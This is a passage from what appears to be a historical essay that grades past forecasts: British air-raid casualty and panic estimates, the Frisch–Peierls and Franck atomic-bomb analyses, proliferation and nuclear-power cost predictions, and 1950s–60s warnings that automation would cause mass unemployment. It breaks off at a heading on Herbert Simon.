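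The forecast of 600,000 deaths is, strictly speaking, untested, because Germany never bombed at the assumed rate. But the assumed ratio of casualties to tons of bombs can be checked at any tonnage, and it was wrong.

One defence of the ratio is that it would have been right if the government had not acted on it. Britain evacuated children, built shelters and blacked out its streets, and Titmuss thinks these measures explain part of the difference. As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of the people in the target area had left, which is probably generous, and shelters reduced the danger to the rest by a quarter. A ratio of 50 would then fall to about 28, which is still too high, but the corrected ratio of 38 would fall to about 21, close to what happened. Precautions and bad counting could therefore together account for most of the error in the cities.

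Shelters were only part of the reason casualties were lower than forecast, however. In November 1940 about six in ten people in central London were sleeping in their own homes, and only four per cent in the Underground. Londoners had also sheltered during the raids of 1917–18, so the original ratio already included some of the benefit of sheltering.

### Whether people panicked

The psychiatrists' forecast was wrong even allowing for the lighter bombing. At their ratio of three to one, the casualties that did occur would have produced more than half a million psychiatric cases by the end of 1941, but the actual number was far lower. Titmuss cites a study of more than 28,000 patients seen at clinics in England and Wales between 1940 and 1942, in which psychiatrists connected only about three per cent of cases with air raids. Hospitals and clinics saw fewer neurotic patients than before.

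Other evidence points the same way. Suicides among women fell by about a fifth between the mid-1930s and 1941, but this is weak evidence because suicide usually falls in wartime. In the First World War it fell even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Absence from work is more informative. Government researchers found that it depended almost entirely on damage to people's houses. Workers who had lost their homes for good missed about six days on average, which does not seem long for finding somewhere else to live. In the spring of 1941 thousands of people walked out of the bombed cities each evening to sleep in the country, and officials feared that morale was giving way. But unless their houses were badly damaged, these people missed no more work than those who slept at home.

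Not all historians accept this picture. Jones mentions Angus Calder, who found evidence of "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic", and Clive Ponting, who thought that the spirit of the Blitz owed more to propaganda and censorship than to reality. Some of the evidence also came from people with a reason to be reassuring. The psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis found no significant rise in mental illness in 1942, in a report the government wanted so it could convince Washington that the British had not lost their nerve.

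Some illness may also have gone uncounted. Tom Harrisson, a founder of the research organisation Mass-Observation, suggested in 1941 that traumatised people were going to bed and staying there without seeing a doctor. Durodie, Jones and colleagues, in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (2004), re-examined the medical literature and found little sign of an appreciable rise in hospital admissions for mental illness. They left open whether physical complaints without an obvious cause, such as indigestion, had increased. They also note that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital, which would have kept admissions down. It is quite plausible that a large amount of distress was hidden, but this would not bear out the forecasts, because psychiatrists had predicted that patients would overwhelm the clinics and the government had feared mobs at the railway stations.

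The psychiatrists had compared frightened civilians with disciplined soldiers and assumed the soldiers had every advantage. Titmuss suggests that civilians had advantages too. They could stay with their families, they had jobs to do, and they could leave if the strain became too much. He thinks knowing they could leave helped people to stay.

### Homes and evacuation

The planners did better on housing, where their forecast of mass damage partly held up. They expected bombs to destroy at least 500,000 houses in the first year of a major war and substantially damage another one to two million. By May 1944 bombing had destroyed about 175,000 houses or damaged them beyond repair. The official count of other damaged houses was about three million, but it included many houses more than once. The forecast was too high for houses destroyed. Titmuss nevertheless concludes that the planners underestimated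 the damage each ton of bombs would do, whereas they had overestimated the casualties it would cause.

The planners gave little thought to people who would lose their homes. For every civilian killed in the London raids, about 35 had to leave their homes temporarily or permanently. More than two million people had become homeless by June 1941, and Titmuss says the size of the problem surprised the authorities. The government could have predicted it fairly directly from its own housing figures. But planners who expected most of the victims to be dead, in hospital or fleeing would not have thought about how to house them.

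In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and Frank Garwood forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry, but they did not mention homelessness. An official book of 1947 reported that a later raid by about 500 bombers had matched their forecast of damage and casualties exactly. Titmuss found that 330 bombers had taken part and had dropped half the number of bombs that Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb had done about twice as much harm as they forecast.

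Evacuation proved justified, though the government had decided on it for the wrong reason. Titmuss writes that the first committee on the subject, in 1931, saw its task as controlling "a disorderly general flight" and suggested putting a police cordon around London. Evacuation saved children's lives. During the raids by aircraft, children under fifteen went into hospital with injuries at less than half the rate of women under 65, and Titmuss attributes the low rates among children to evacuation.

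The expected mass flight did not happen. About 1.4 million people left Greater London in the summer of 1939 and the first weeks of the war, before any bombs had fallen on it. About 900,000 left in the year to mid-1941, which included months of almost nightly bombing. Some of the most frightened people had presumably already left and stayed away, which would make those who remained look braver than the population as a whole. Even so, officials who had planned to hold back a panicked exodus ended up pleading with parents to send their children out of London.

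### What the forecast caused

The most lasting effect was probably on hospitals. In 1926 the Ministry of Health thought London would need 36,000 beds for casualties. The estimate in 1939 was that air-raid victims would need 430,000 beds by the fourth week of war, and a Cabinet committee settled on 300,000 as the most the country could provide. Britain had no national hospital service, so the Ministry had to bring together more than two thousand separately run hospitals, many old and badly equipped. Titmuss calls this the country's first attempt to create a national hospital service.

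When war broke out, hospitals cleared about 140,000 beds for casualties who did not come. Titmuss records that the old, the chronically ill and expectant mothers were among those who lost their places. In the first eight months the emergency scheme treated about 82,000 sick soldiers and only 1,340 civilians, most of them evacuated children. The scheme also gave many hospitals better equipment and specialist units they had lacked. The badly wrong forecast therefore harmed the patients who lost their places but probably helped many later ones.

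The casualty estimate's effect on diplomacy is harder to measure. Winston Churchill wrote afterwards that anyone in government who considered a quarrel with Hitler had to picture "ruin and slaughter" in the capital. People outside the government were afraid too. The historian Harold James quotes Clement Attlee, the leader of the Labour Party, as saying that another world war would mean "the end of civilisation". During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, the British government was handing out 38 million gas masks. The expected casualties probably influenced that decision. But ministers had other reasons to avoid a war, including the memory of the last one, and nobody can say what they would have done if the estimate had been a tenth of the size.

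### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

One could argue that the planners were wrong only about the date. Within a few years bombers destroyed whole cities. The raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 killed roughly 37,000 people, those on Dresden in February 1945 about 25,000, and one night's raid on Tokyo that March perhaps 100,000. Anyone who predicted in 1937 that air forces would be able to kill civilians in such numbers was right.

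The ratio was still too high for Germany. Fifty casualties per ton, a third of them fatal, means about 17 deaths per ton. The Allies dropped roughly 9,000 tons on Hamburg and 3,900 on Dresden, killing about four people per ton in Hamburg and six in Dresden. In Tokyo, about 1,700 tons of bombs killed nearly sixty people per ton, because they were mostly incendiaries and the fires spread through crowded districts of wooden houses. The British estimates covered only high explosive. The planners expected fire to add to the casualties but did not estimate by how much, although Churchill had warned Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of attack.

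An error about the date also matters a great deal to someone who has to act on a forecast. A minister deciding whether to risk war in September 1938 needed to know what the German air force could do that autumn, and a correct forecast of what American bombers would do to Tokyo in 1945 would not have helped.

The date does affect how we judge the forecast of panic. *Public Panic and Morale* (2006), another study by Jones and colleagues, found that panic was rare in wartime Britain, but attributed people's resilience partly to Germany's inability to deliver a concentrated attack. Titmuss also concedes that an earlier and heavier attack might not have refuted the fears about morale so emphatically. The raids on Hamburg give some idea of what could have happened. Around a million people fled the city, the kind of exodus British officials had expected from London. Yet the German government did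 not fall, and the war continued for almost two more years.

We therefore do not know whether civilians in an unprepared London would have held out under 700 tons of bombs a day, and the planners were wrong to treat the answer as known. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1955), in *Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, found that people had given comparatively little thought to the social consequences of "truly major bombing", even though a single aircraft could by then destroy a city with an atomic bomb.

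## Atomic energy: forecasts made before the bomb and before the power station

The planners who forecast air-raid casualties had too few past raids to extrapolate from, and the physicists who first forecast the effects of an atomic bomb had no past cases at all. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, wrote a short paper about such a bomb, which would be made from a kind of uranium that nobody had yet separated in useful amounts. Ten years later, economists in Chicago published a study of how atomic electricity would affect industry, several years before the first commercial atomic power station opened.

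Physicists estimated how much energy a lump of uranium could release before it blew itself apart, and economists estimated what atomic power would cost and how much that could affect each industry. Forecasts that depended only on these physical and economic limits were mostly accurate. Forecasts of what governments, electricity companies and voters would do were much less reliable, even when the same people made them.

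### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, a chain reaction begins. In a block of ordinary uranium the reaction dies out, because uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons.

Several physicists had tried to keep a chain reaction going by mixing the uranium with water, which slows the neutrons down. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* explained why this could never make an effective bomb. With slow neutrons, the reaction needs at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In that time the hot uranium expands enough for the neutrons to escape, and the reaction stops. The explosion would be about as strong as one from the same weight of ordinary explosive.

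They suggested using nearly pure uranium-235, which fast neutrons can split. A fast neutron would cover the 2.6 centimetres to the next nucleus in less than three billionths of a second. The reaction would then grow about 25,000 times faster, and the metal would not have time to fly apart before releasing a large amount of energy. They estimated the energy as

E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of the sphere, r its radius and τ the time the reaction takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. The critical radius, r₀, is the size at which fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as they escape through the surface. For a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, with twice the critical radius, the formula gives about a tenth of all the energy in the uranium, or several thousand tons of dynamite. A one-kilogram bomb, only just above the critical size, would release about 500 times less. In the non-technical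 part of the memorandum they gave a round figure of 1,000 tons.

Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at 600 grams, which was far too low. A note added in 1994 calls the mistake "a surprising slip". They had assumed that each nucleus presented a target to neutrons about three times its true size. With the correct figure, a neutron travels three times as far between collisions, so the critical radius triples and the critical mass is 27 times as large, or about 16 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

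The mistake made little difference to Frisch and Peierls's forecasts of what the bomb would do to a city, but it made them badly underestimate how hard the bomb would be to build. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing the uranium for a one-kilogram bomb would take ten days, and for a 64-kilogram bomb, 640 days. They also thought that a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention, but the American plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed tens of thousands of people. Frisch and Peierls had at least named the critical size as their one real uncertainty and warned that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build. The air-raid planners had not told their colleagues which of their numbers was uncertain.

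The memorandum reached the government through Henry Tizard, who chaired its committee on the scientific study of air warfare. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Tizard had another committee set up to investigate, and that committee's 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme. The low figure for the critical mass probably helped, since a bomb that needed a pound of uranium must have looked much more practical than one that needed a hundredweight.

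### What the bomb did

Frisch and Peierls wrote that the blast would destroy life over an area that would "probably cover the center of a big city". The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT, about fifteen times their estimate, and destroyed nearly five square miles. Their forecast of the blast still held up, because the area of damage grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power. A bomb of the 1,000 tons they estimated would have destroyed most of a square mile.

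Frisch and Peierls also claimed that no material or structure could resist the explosion. This was only partly right, because the shells of several concrete buildings were still standing close to the centre of Hiroshima, although nearly everyone inside had died. Their forecast did not mention fire, which killed many of the people the blast had trapped.

Frisch and Peierls's forecast of radiation in their memorandum was partly right. They expected that anyone who entered the bombed area would die, even days after the explosion. At Hiroshima, rescuers and relatives went in within hours, and most of them survived. The bomb had exploded about 600 metres up, so most of the radioactive material rose with the cloud instead of settling on the ruins. Frisch and Peierls had admitted that they could not tell where this material would go. They also suggested that wind could carry it for miles and kill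 people. This happened in March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb close to the ground at Bikini Atoll. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away, and one of them died.

Frisch and Peierls were right that the bomb could hardly be used without killing large numbers of civilians. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, most of them civilians. Frisch and Peierls also thought that the prospect of civilian deaths might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use. This forecast of Britain's response failed, though the word "might" makes it difficult to grade. After years of bombing German cities, Britain formally agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, and in 1947 it decided to build its own.

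The Frisch–Peierls memorandum stated that no shelter would be effective on a large scale, though deep cellars or tunnels might be fairly safe from radiation. This proved correct in 1945. A few people in tunnels close to the explosion at Nagasaki survived, but neither Nagasaki nor Hiroshima could have sheltered its population that way. Switzerland later built shelter places for almost everyone in the country, but no war has tested them.

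The memorandum's most influential idea was that the best answer to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Frisch and Peierls therefore wanted Britain to start production even if it never meant to attack anyone. Germany never came close to having a bomb, so their forecast was never tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons for forty years and neither used them. That fits the forecast, but both countries had other reasons to avoid a war, and they came close to one over Cuba in 1962. We also can't tell from one case how likely deterrence was to fail.

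### How long the American lead would last

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the American government a secret report on the politics of the bomb. James Franck, a German-born physicist and Nobel laureate, chaired the group. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) examined the ways the United States might keep its monopoly on the bomb and argued that none would work.

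The committee argued that secrecy would not work for long, because the basic science was common knowledge and Russian physicists had understood its implications in 1940. Controlling the world's uranium would not work either. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, so it very probably had large deposits, and the old mines in Czechoslovakia lay outside Western control. America's superior industry would only give it more and better bombs. The committee concluded that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw even.

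The forecast held up if overcoming the head start means building a working bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. People with more access to information made less accurate forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years, partly because he thought it was short of good uranium ore. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

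The committee was also somewhat lucky, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. If this saved a year or two, as historians often suggest, Soviet scientists working alone would have succeeded in 1950 or 1951. The committee would then have been slightly wrong about the date but still right that the monopoly would last only a few years.

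The forecast of nuclear parity was partly right. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States and just over ten years after the report. But the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads, and the Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s.

Franck and his colleagues underestimated how powerful the weapons themselves would become. They thought that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the first test produced roughly that the following month. They made no allowance for hydrogen bombs, and by 1954 the United States had tested one about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

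The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. This held up quite well. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had set up a special committee with enormous resources to build a Soviet bomb. The report proposed to prevent such a race by showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then offering to give it up under international control. Nobody tried this, so the forecast that it would improve the chances of agreement is untested. Only days later, a panel of senior physicists advised against a demonstration. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, signed by Arthur Compton, said that the panel could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and claimed no special competence in political or military problems.

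The committee's forecast of how the arms race would go was much less successful. Franck and colleagues thought that having more bombs than an enemy would not protect the United States, because the enemy could hide bombs in every major city and set them off together. The temptation, they wrote, "may be overwhelming". They thought that without an international agreement, the only protection was to scatter the country's industry and city populations so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The government never moved the cities, and no such attack came.

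They argued partly that the United States would find it hard to retaliate, because aircraft would have to carry the bombs. Long-range missiles, especially those on submarines, later removed this difficulty. Frisch and Peierls also knew nothing about such missiles, but they had expected the threat of retaliation to be the best protection available. Although the two groups agreed about the physics, they disagreed about what a frightened government would do.

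### How many countries would have the bomb

By 1960 Britain and France had also tested atomic bombs, and many people expected many more countries to follow. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that year that China and several other states would have nuclear weapons within six years at most. He called it a certainty that some of these bombs would go off within ten years. The forecast failed. China did test a bomb in 1964, but several other states did not get nuclear weapons within six years, and no bomb went off in war or by accident.

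In a television debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In 1963, as president, he said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Five countries had them at the end of 1964 and about seven at the end of the 1970s, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them. By the mid-2020s there were nine, not counting South Africa, which had built six bombs and then dismantled them.

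These forecasts used much the same reasoning as the Franck Report: the science was public and reactors were spreading, so any competent industrial country could build a bomb. This was largely true. Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Canada and Italy could all have built one, and Sweden worked on it for years before giving up. But the forecasters said little about whether these countries would want to. Many had American protection, bombs were expensive, and both superpowers pressed their allies not to build them. The Soviet Union obviously wanted a bomb in 1945, so Franck's committee only had to estimate how soon it could build one.

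Kennedy also used the prospect of more nuclear states as a warning, to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. His 1963 statement is perhaps best read as a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. Most governments eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which may have prevented what he described. If so, his warning is untested. But the treaty can't explain why the forecast for 1964 failed, because the treaty did not exist until four years later.

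### What cheap power could add to a country's income

In the late 1940s, the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics, at the University of Chicago, studied the peaceful uses of atomic energy. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (1950), a study led by Marschak and Schurr, compared the cost of atomic and conventional power. It then examined industries that might use atomic power, including aluminium, steel, glass, fertiliser, cement, bricks, railways and home heating. The last part covered whole economies and whether atomic power could help poor regions industrialise.

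A country's spending on electricity limits how much it can save when the price falls. Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion and spends $2 billion of it on electricity. If the price halves, it can buy the same electricity for $1 billion and spend the other $1 billion on something else, which is in effect a 1 per cent rise in income. In general, the gain is roughly the input's share of costs multiplied by the fall in its price, here 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Even if electricity became free, the saving on what people already used could not exceed 2 per cent of income. Economists have since applied the same arithmetic to AI.

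This is a limit on savings in existing uses. The total gain can be larger because people will use more electricity when it is cheaper. Suppose they use twice as much at half the price. They value the extra electricity at about three-quarters of the old price, on average, and pay half, so they gain a quarter of the old price on each extra unit. The extra electricity would have cost $2 billion at the old price, so they gain another $0.5 billion, which raises the total gain from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

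A calculation that counts only the saving on existing use can be badly wrong for very large price changes. If the price of electricity falls to a hundredth of its old level, that saving is just under 2 per cent of income. But if people use so much more electricity that they keep spending 2 per cent of their income on it, the gain is nearly 10 per cent.

The calculation is also of little use when a cheaper input makes new things possible. An economist in 1890 who multiplied the tiny share of income then spent on electricity by any plausible fall in its price would have predicted almost no effect. Nobody could have learned from the 1890 accounts that electricity would later change how engineers laid out factories and what people had in their kitchens.

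The share of a country's income spent on electricity has to include everything that power companies sell, because household bills leave out the electricity used to make aluminium and, through it, aircraft. Even then, the share doesn't capture the later gains that come when cheaper power makes machines and buildings cheaper and so encourages investment. The share can be even more misleading as a guide to losses. A country that spends 2 per cent of its income on electricity would lose far more than 2 per cent if the electricity stopped.

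By a rough calculation, halving the cost of generating electricity in the United States in the mid-1950s would have added less than half of 1 per cent to national income, not counting any gain from new uses of electricity. The economist Richard Tybout, in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning* (1957), put the country's generating capacity at 116 million kilowatts in 1955. At half capacity, its power stations would produce about 510 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical cost for a new coal-fired station, that output would cost $3.6 billion, or 0.9 per cent of a national product of about $400 billion.

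### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Some of his defenders think he had fusion in mind, which would make the forecast untested. Most listeners probably thought he meant the uranium reactors his agency was developing, and the forecast was wrong about those.

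Strauss's remark was also out of line with what his own staff believed. Tybout traces the most authoritative cost estimate of the time to a speech that W. Kenneth Davis, of the Commission's reactor division, prepared for October 1954, four weeks after the remark. The estimate put atomic power at about three times the cost of competing conventional power.

People may have expected very cheap power because uranium holds so much energy. Tybout calculated that one pound contains as much as 1,260 tons of coal. But the cost-share calculation also applies to a power station's own costs. On his assumptions about recycling fuel, uranium metal would account for less than 0.02 mills of a total cost of 7 to 10 mills per kilowatt-hour, or about a quarter of 1 per cent. Free uranium would therefore hardly have changed the bill. The Cowles economists had already pointed this out. Harvard Business Review's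 *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), which summarised their work, stressed that a significant part of the cost was capital charges, not raw uranium or thorium. That point has held up very well, since building a nuclear power station is still most of the expense, and customers must also pay for the wires that deliver the power.

The economists were also sensible about where people could use atomic power. Even a small reactor needs several feet of concrete to block radiation, which rules out putting one in a house or a car. Tybout wrote that Marschak and Schurr thought reactors could heat districts economically only in cities with about 10,000 people per square mile and long, cold winters. He added that nuclear merchant ships looked far too expensive, citing Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme and expected nuclear fuel for a commercial ship to cost about fifty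 times as much as oil.

Tybout concluded from limits like these that nuclear energy could supply at most a quarter to a third of American energy needs unless people changed how they lived and travelled. The forecast was correct, since the share has never reached 10 per cent, but a maximum three times the actual share would have been little help to anyone deciding how many reactors to build.

### The cost and growth of nuclear power

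Forecasts of actual growth were worse. Tybout collected four, which put nuclear plants at between 62 and 70 per cent of new American generating capacity in 1980. Their close agreement is not reassuring, because they were not independent. Davis wrote one and co-wrote another. An engineer at General Electric, which was selling reactors, prepared the third for a government panel, and the panel adjusted it slightly to make the fourth. Davis had relied partly on the idea that electricity companies would follow one another into nuclear power.

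Tybout used the panel's forecast to estimate that nuclear plants would generate 316 billion kilowatt-hours in 1975. They generated about 173 billion, so the estimate partly held up. The energy consultant Palmer Putnam had assumed that 70 per cent of American electricity would be nuclear in 2000, but the true figure was about 20 per cent. American electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century.

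European plans were at least as optimistic. Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, announced that it would need 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967, but its members had built only a small fraction of that by then. A 1957 study forecast that Brazil would benefit from nuclear power by 1965, but the country's first nuclear power station started up in 1982.

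The main problem was cost. In the mid-1960s, the industry expected to build reactors for about $290 per kilowatt, but those due to open in the mid-1980s were costing about $2,225 (both in 1979 dollars). Manufacturers had moved quickly to reactors much larger than those they had experience with, and assumed that costs would fall with practice. Regulators then tightened safety rules while many plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign and replace completed work.

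Some of this was visible in 1957. Estimates for the Commission's first five experimental reactor projects had already risen by 36 to 89 per cent. Davis and a colleague had also assumed that plants would run at 70 to 80 per cent of capacity. Tybout, who had no better data than the Commission but was not promoting reactors, noted that the average over a plant's life might well be 55 per cent, which would raise the cost of each kilowatt-hour by about a fifth. Up to 1980 the largest American reactors averaged about 54 per cent.

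Atomic power never became much cheaper than power from coal, so forecasts of how cheap atomic power would affect the economy, including any in the Cowles study, remain untested.

### Accidents, waste and public opposition

The Cowles study took radiation into account and listed shielding among the reasons reactors were large and expensive. But none of its three parts covered accidents, waste or public opposition, which did more to shape the nuclear industry than the price of power for uses such as brickmaking. The cost-share calculation couldn't have revealed these problems, because it puts an upper limit on what a country can gain from cheaper power and doesn't measure the damage a power station might do.

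By 1957, though, specialists had foreseen accidents. Tybout reports that an official study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Some of the experts refused to say how likely such an accident was, and the others gave odds between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Private insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for harm to the public, so Congress agreed to cover up to $500 million more.

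The estimate of harm was reasonable. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about thirty people within months, and an international review later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed, though others give much higher figures. The estimated odds look too optimistic. By the early 2020s the world's reactors had run for a combined total of nearly 20,000 years, and four of them, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 2011, had released large amounts of radioactive material. That is about one release per 5,000 reactor-years, twenty times the most pessimistic estimate. However, the experts were considering American reactors, none of which has had a release on that scale.

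Tybout calculated from the most pessimistic odds that, with 100 reactors, an ordinary American would have a one in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident each year, compared with one in 5,000 for a road accident. A large part of the public was unconvinced, although the arithmetic is correct and many engineers must have expected it to persuade people. Iklé's distinction between predicting facts and predicting what they will mean to people applies here, since the experts had a fair idea of the harm but very little idea of how people would feel about it.

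Waste caused similar trouble. The Commission's cost estimates included disposal plants, but the harder problem has been finding a place where people will accept the waste. The United States planned a permanent store for spent fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and abandoned it after years of opposition from the state.

Opposition could stop even a completed plant from operating. Austria finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in the 1970s. In a referendum in November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted against switching it on.

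## Automation: the end of work forecast in the 1950s and 1960s

Norbert Wiener and Herbert Simon both expected machines to be able to do most human work before long, but they disagreed about how this would affect workers. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it would cause disastrous unemployment. Simon, an economist who helped to found the field of artificial intelligence, thought nearly everyone would still have a job and would earn far more. The atomic scientists of the 1940s had disagreed in a similar way, agreeing about the physics of the bomb but not about what governments would do with it.

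It is fair to say that sixty years of high employment have proved Simon right about the automation that has arrived so far. But he was writing about machines that could do any job a person can, and nobody has built those.

### Wiener's letter to the car workers' union

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). A large industrial company had asked him whether it should start making automatic controls. His advice would have been to make a small, cheap, fast computer that took readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, turned shafts in response, and checked their position. Manufacturers could mass-produce one design and program it for different industries. Wiener thought it would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly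 line as his example. He refused to help the company, and suggested that the union might make the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or might prefer to suppress the idea.

Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, or that mass unemployment could come within two years if a war forced employers to replace conscripts with machines. The Korean War began ten months later, and by 1953 American unemployment was down to 2.9 per cent. This hardly tests the two-year forecast, because the war never emptied the factories of workers, and according to Time's *Science* column Wiener usually had a third world war in mind. The longer forecast can be tested more fairly, and it failed. Unemployment averaged less than 7 per cent in every year from 1959 to 1969, and was 3.5 per cent in 1969.

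Wiener was right that members of Reuther's union would lose jobs. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts the first wave of losses at more than a million factory workers, 160,000 of them in the union. But other factories were hiring, and the total number of American factory jobs kept rising until 1979. Wiener's description of the machine also held up fairly well, since car makers began installing small programmable controllers around 1970. The controllers still needed people to work alongside them, so the effect of factories without employees on a country is untested.

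Wiener also made a separate claim about wages. He told Reuther that anyone who competes with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the working conditions of slaves. The New York Times commissioned an essay from him that year but did not print it at the time. In it, as quoted by the blog BeyondTHC, he wrote that the new machines could make the routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price".

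### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

Fifteen years later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, academics and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum with a similar warning. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, and the student leader Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the demand for civil rights, and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee thought cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.

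The committee argued that because most people can buy goods only if they earn wages, workers replaced by machines would no longer be able to buy what the machines made. Factories would then stand idle, and still more people would lose their jobs. The committee said public works could ease the transition, but that in the long run the government should give every family an adequate income as a right.

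The committee thought this had already begun. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. The committee estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, because many had given up looking. It calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It predicted that if automation spread through services, as many experts expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

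That last forecast is precise enough to check. Private employment grew from about 48.6 million people on payrolls in 1964 to about 58 million in 1969. The committee's "if" partly excuses the forecast, since services turned out to be hard to automate. But the committee had also claimed that cybernation was causing the unemployment of the time, and events contradicted that within two years.

In August 1964, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Its members included Reuther, Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission attributed the unemployment to weak demand and concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

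The commission reached this conclusion mostly by arithmetic. If output per hour rises by 2.8 per cent a year, the number of people wanting work grows by 1.9 per cent and average hours fall by 0.4 per cent, then output has to grow by 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4, or about 4.3 per cent a year, to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 the labour force grew by less than 1.9 per cent a year, but output grew by only 2.4 per cent. Another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. In the commission's view, machines helped determine which people lost their jobs, while total spending determined how many stayed out of work and for how long.

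The committee's evidence on productivity looks weak by comparison. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, so three years of growth at a little over 3.5 per cent did not amount to a revolution, especially as the economy was recovering from a recession, when productivity usually rises fast.

The committee was also unlucky in its timing. Johnson had signed a large tax cut less than a month before it wrote to him, and by the end of 1965 unemployment was close to 4 per cent. The commission found that unemployment among people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent in 1965, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. If less educated workers had lacked the abilities that work with the new machines required, employers with more orders to fill should have competed for graduates instead of hiring them. The commission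 compared the labour market to a queue, with the least educated at the back, and thought that employers reach further down the queue when they need more people. Spending on the Vietnam War also helped to bring unemployment down, but this fits the commission's explanation, because war spending adds to demand too.

The commission also published projections by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected 48 per cent of workers to have white-collar jobs, 34 per cent blue-collar jobs and 4 per cent farm jobs in 1975. The actual shares were about 50, 33 and 3.5 per cent, so the forecast of which kinds of work people would do was very close. At the commission's request, the Bureau had assumed that the government would keep demand growing fast enough for 3 per cent unemployment, but the rate in 1975 was 8.5 per cent.

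Rapid automation can't explain that, because productivity growth had slowed sharply. The government, struggling with inflation, had let demand fall. The economist Wassily Leontief had anticipated this problem when he reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He asked how a government could keep its extra spending from being absorbed by higher wages and prices, and complained that the commission had not even raised the question.

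### Simon's two forecasts

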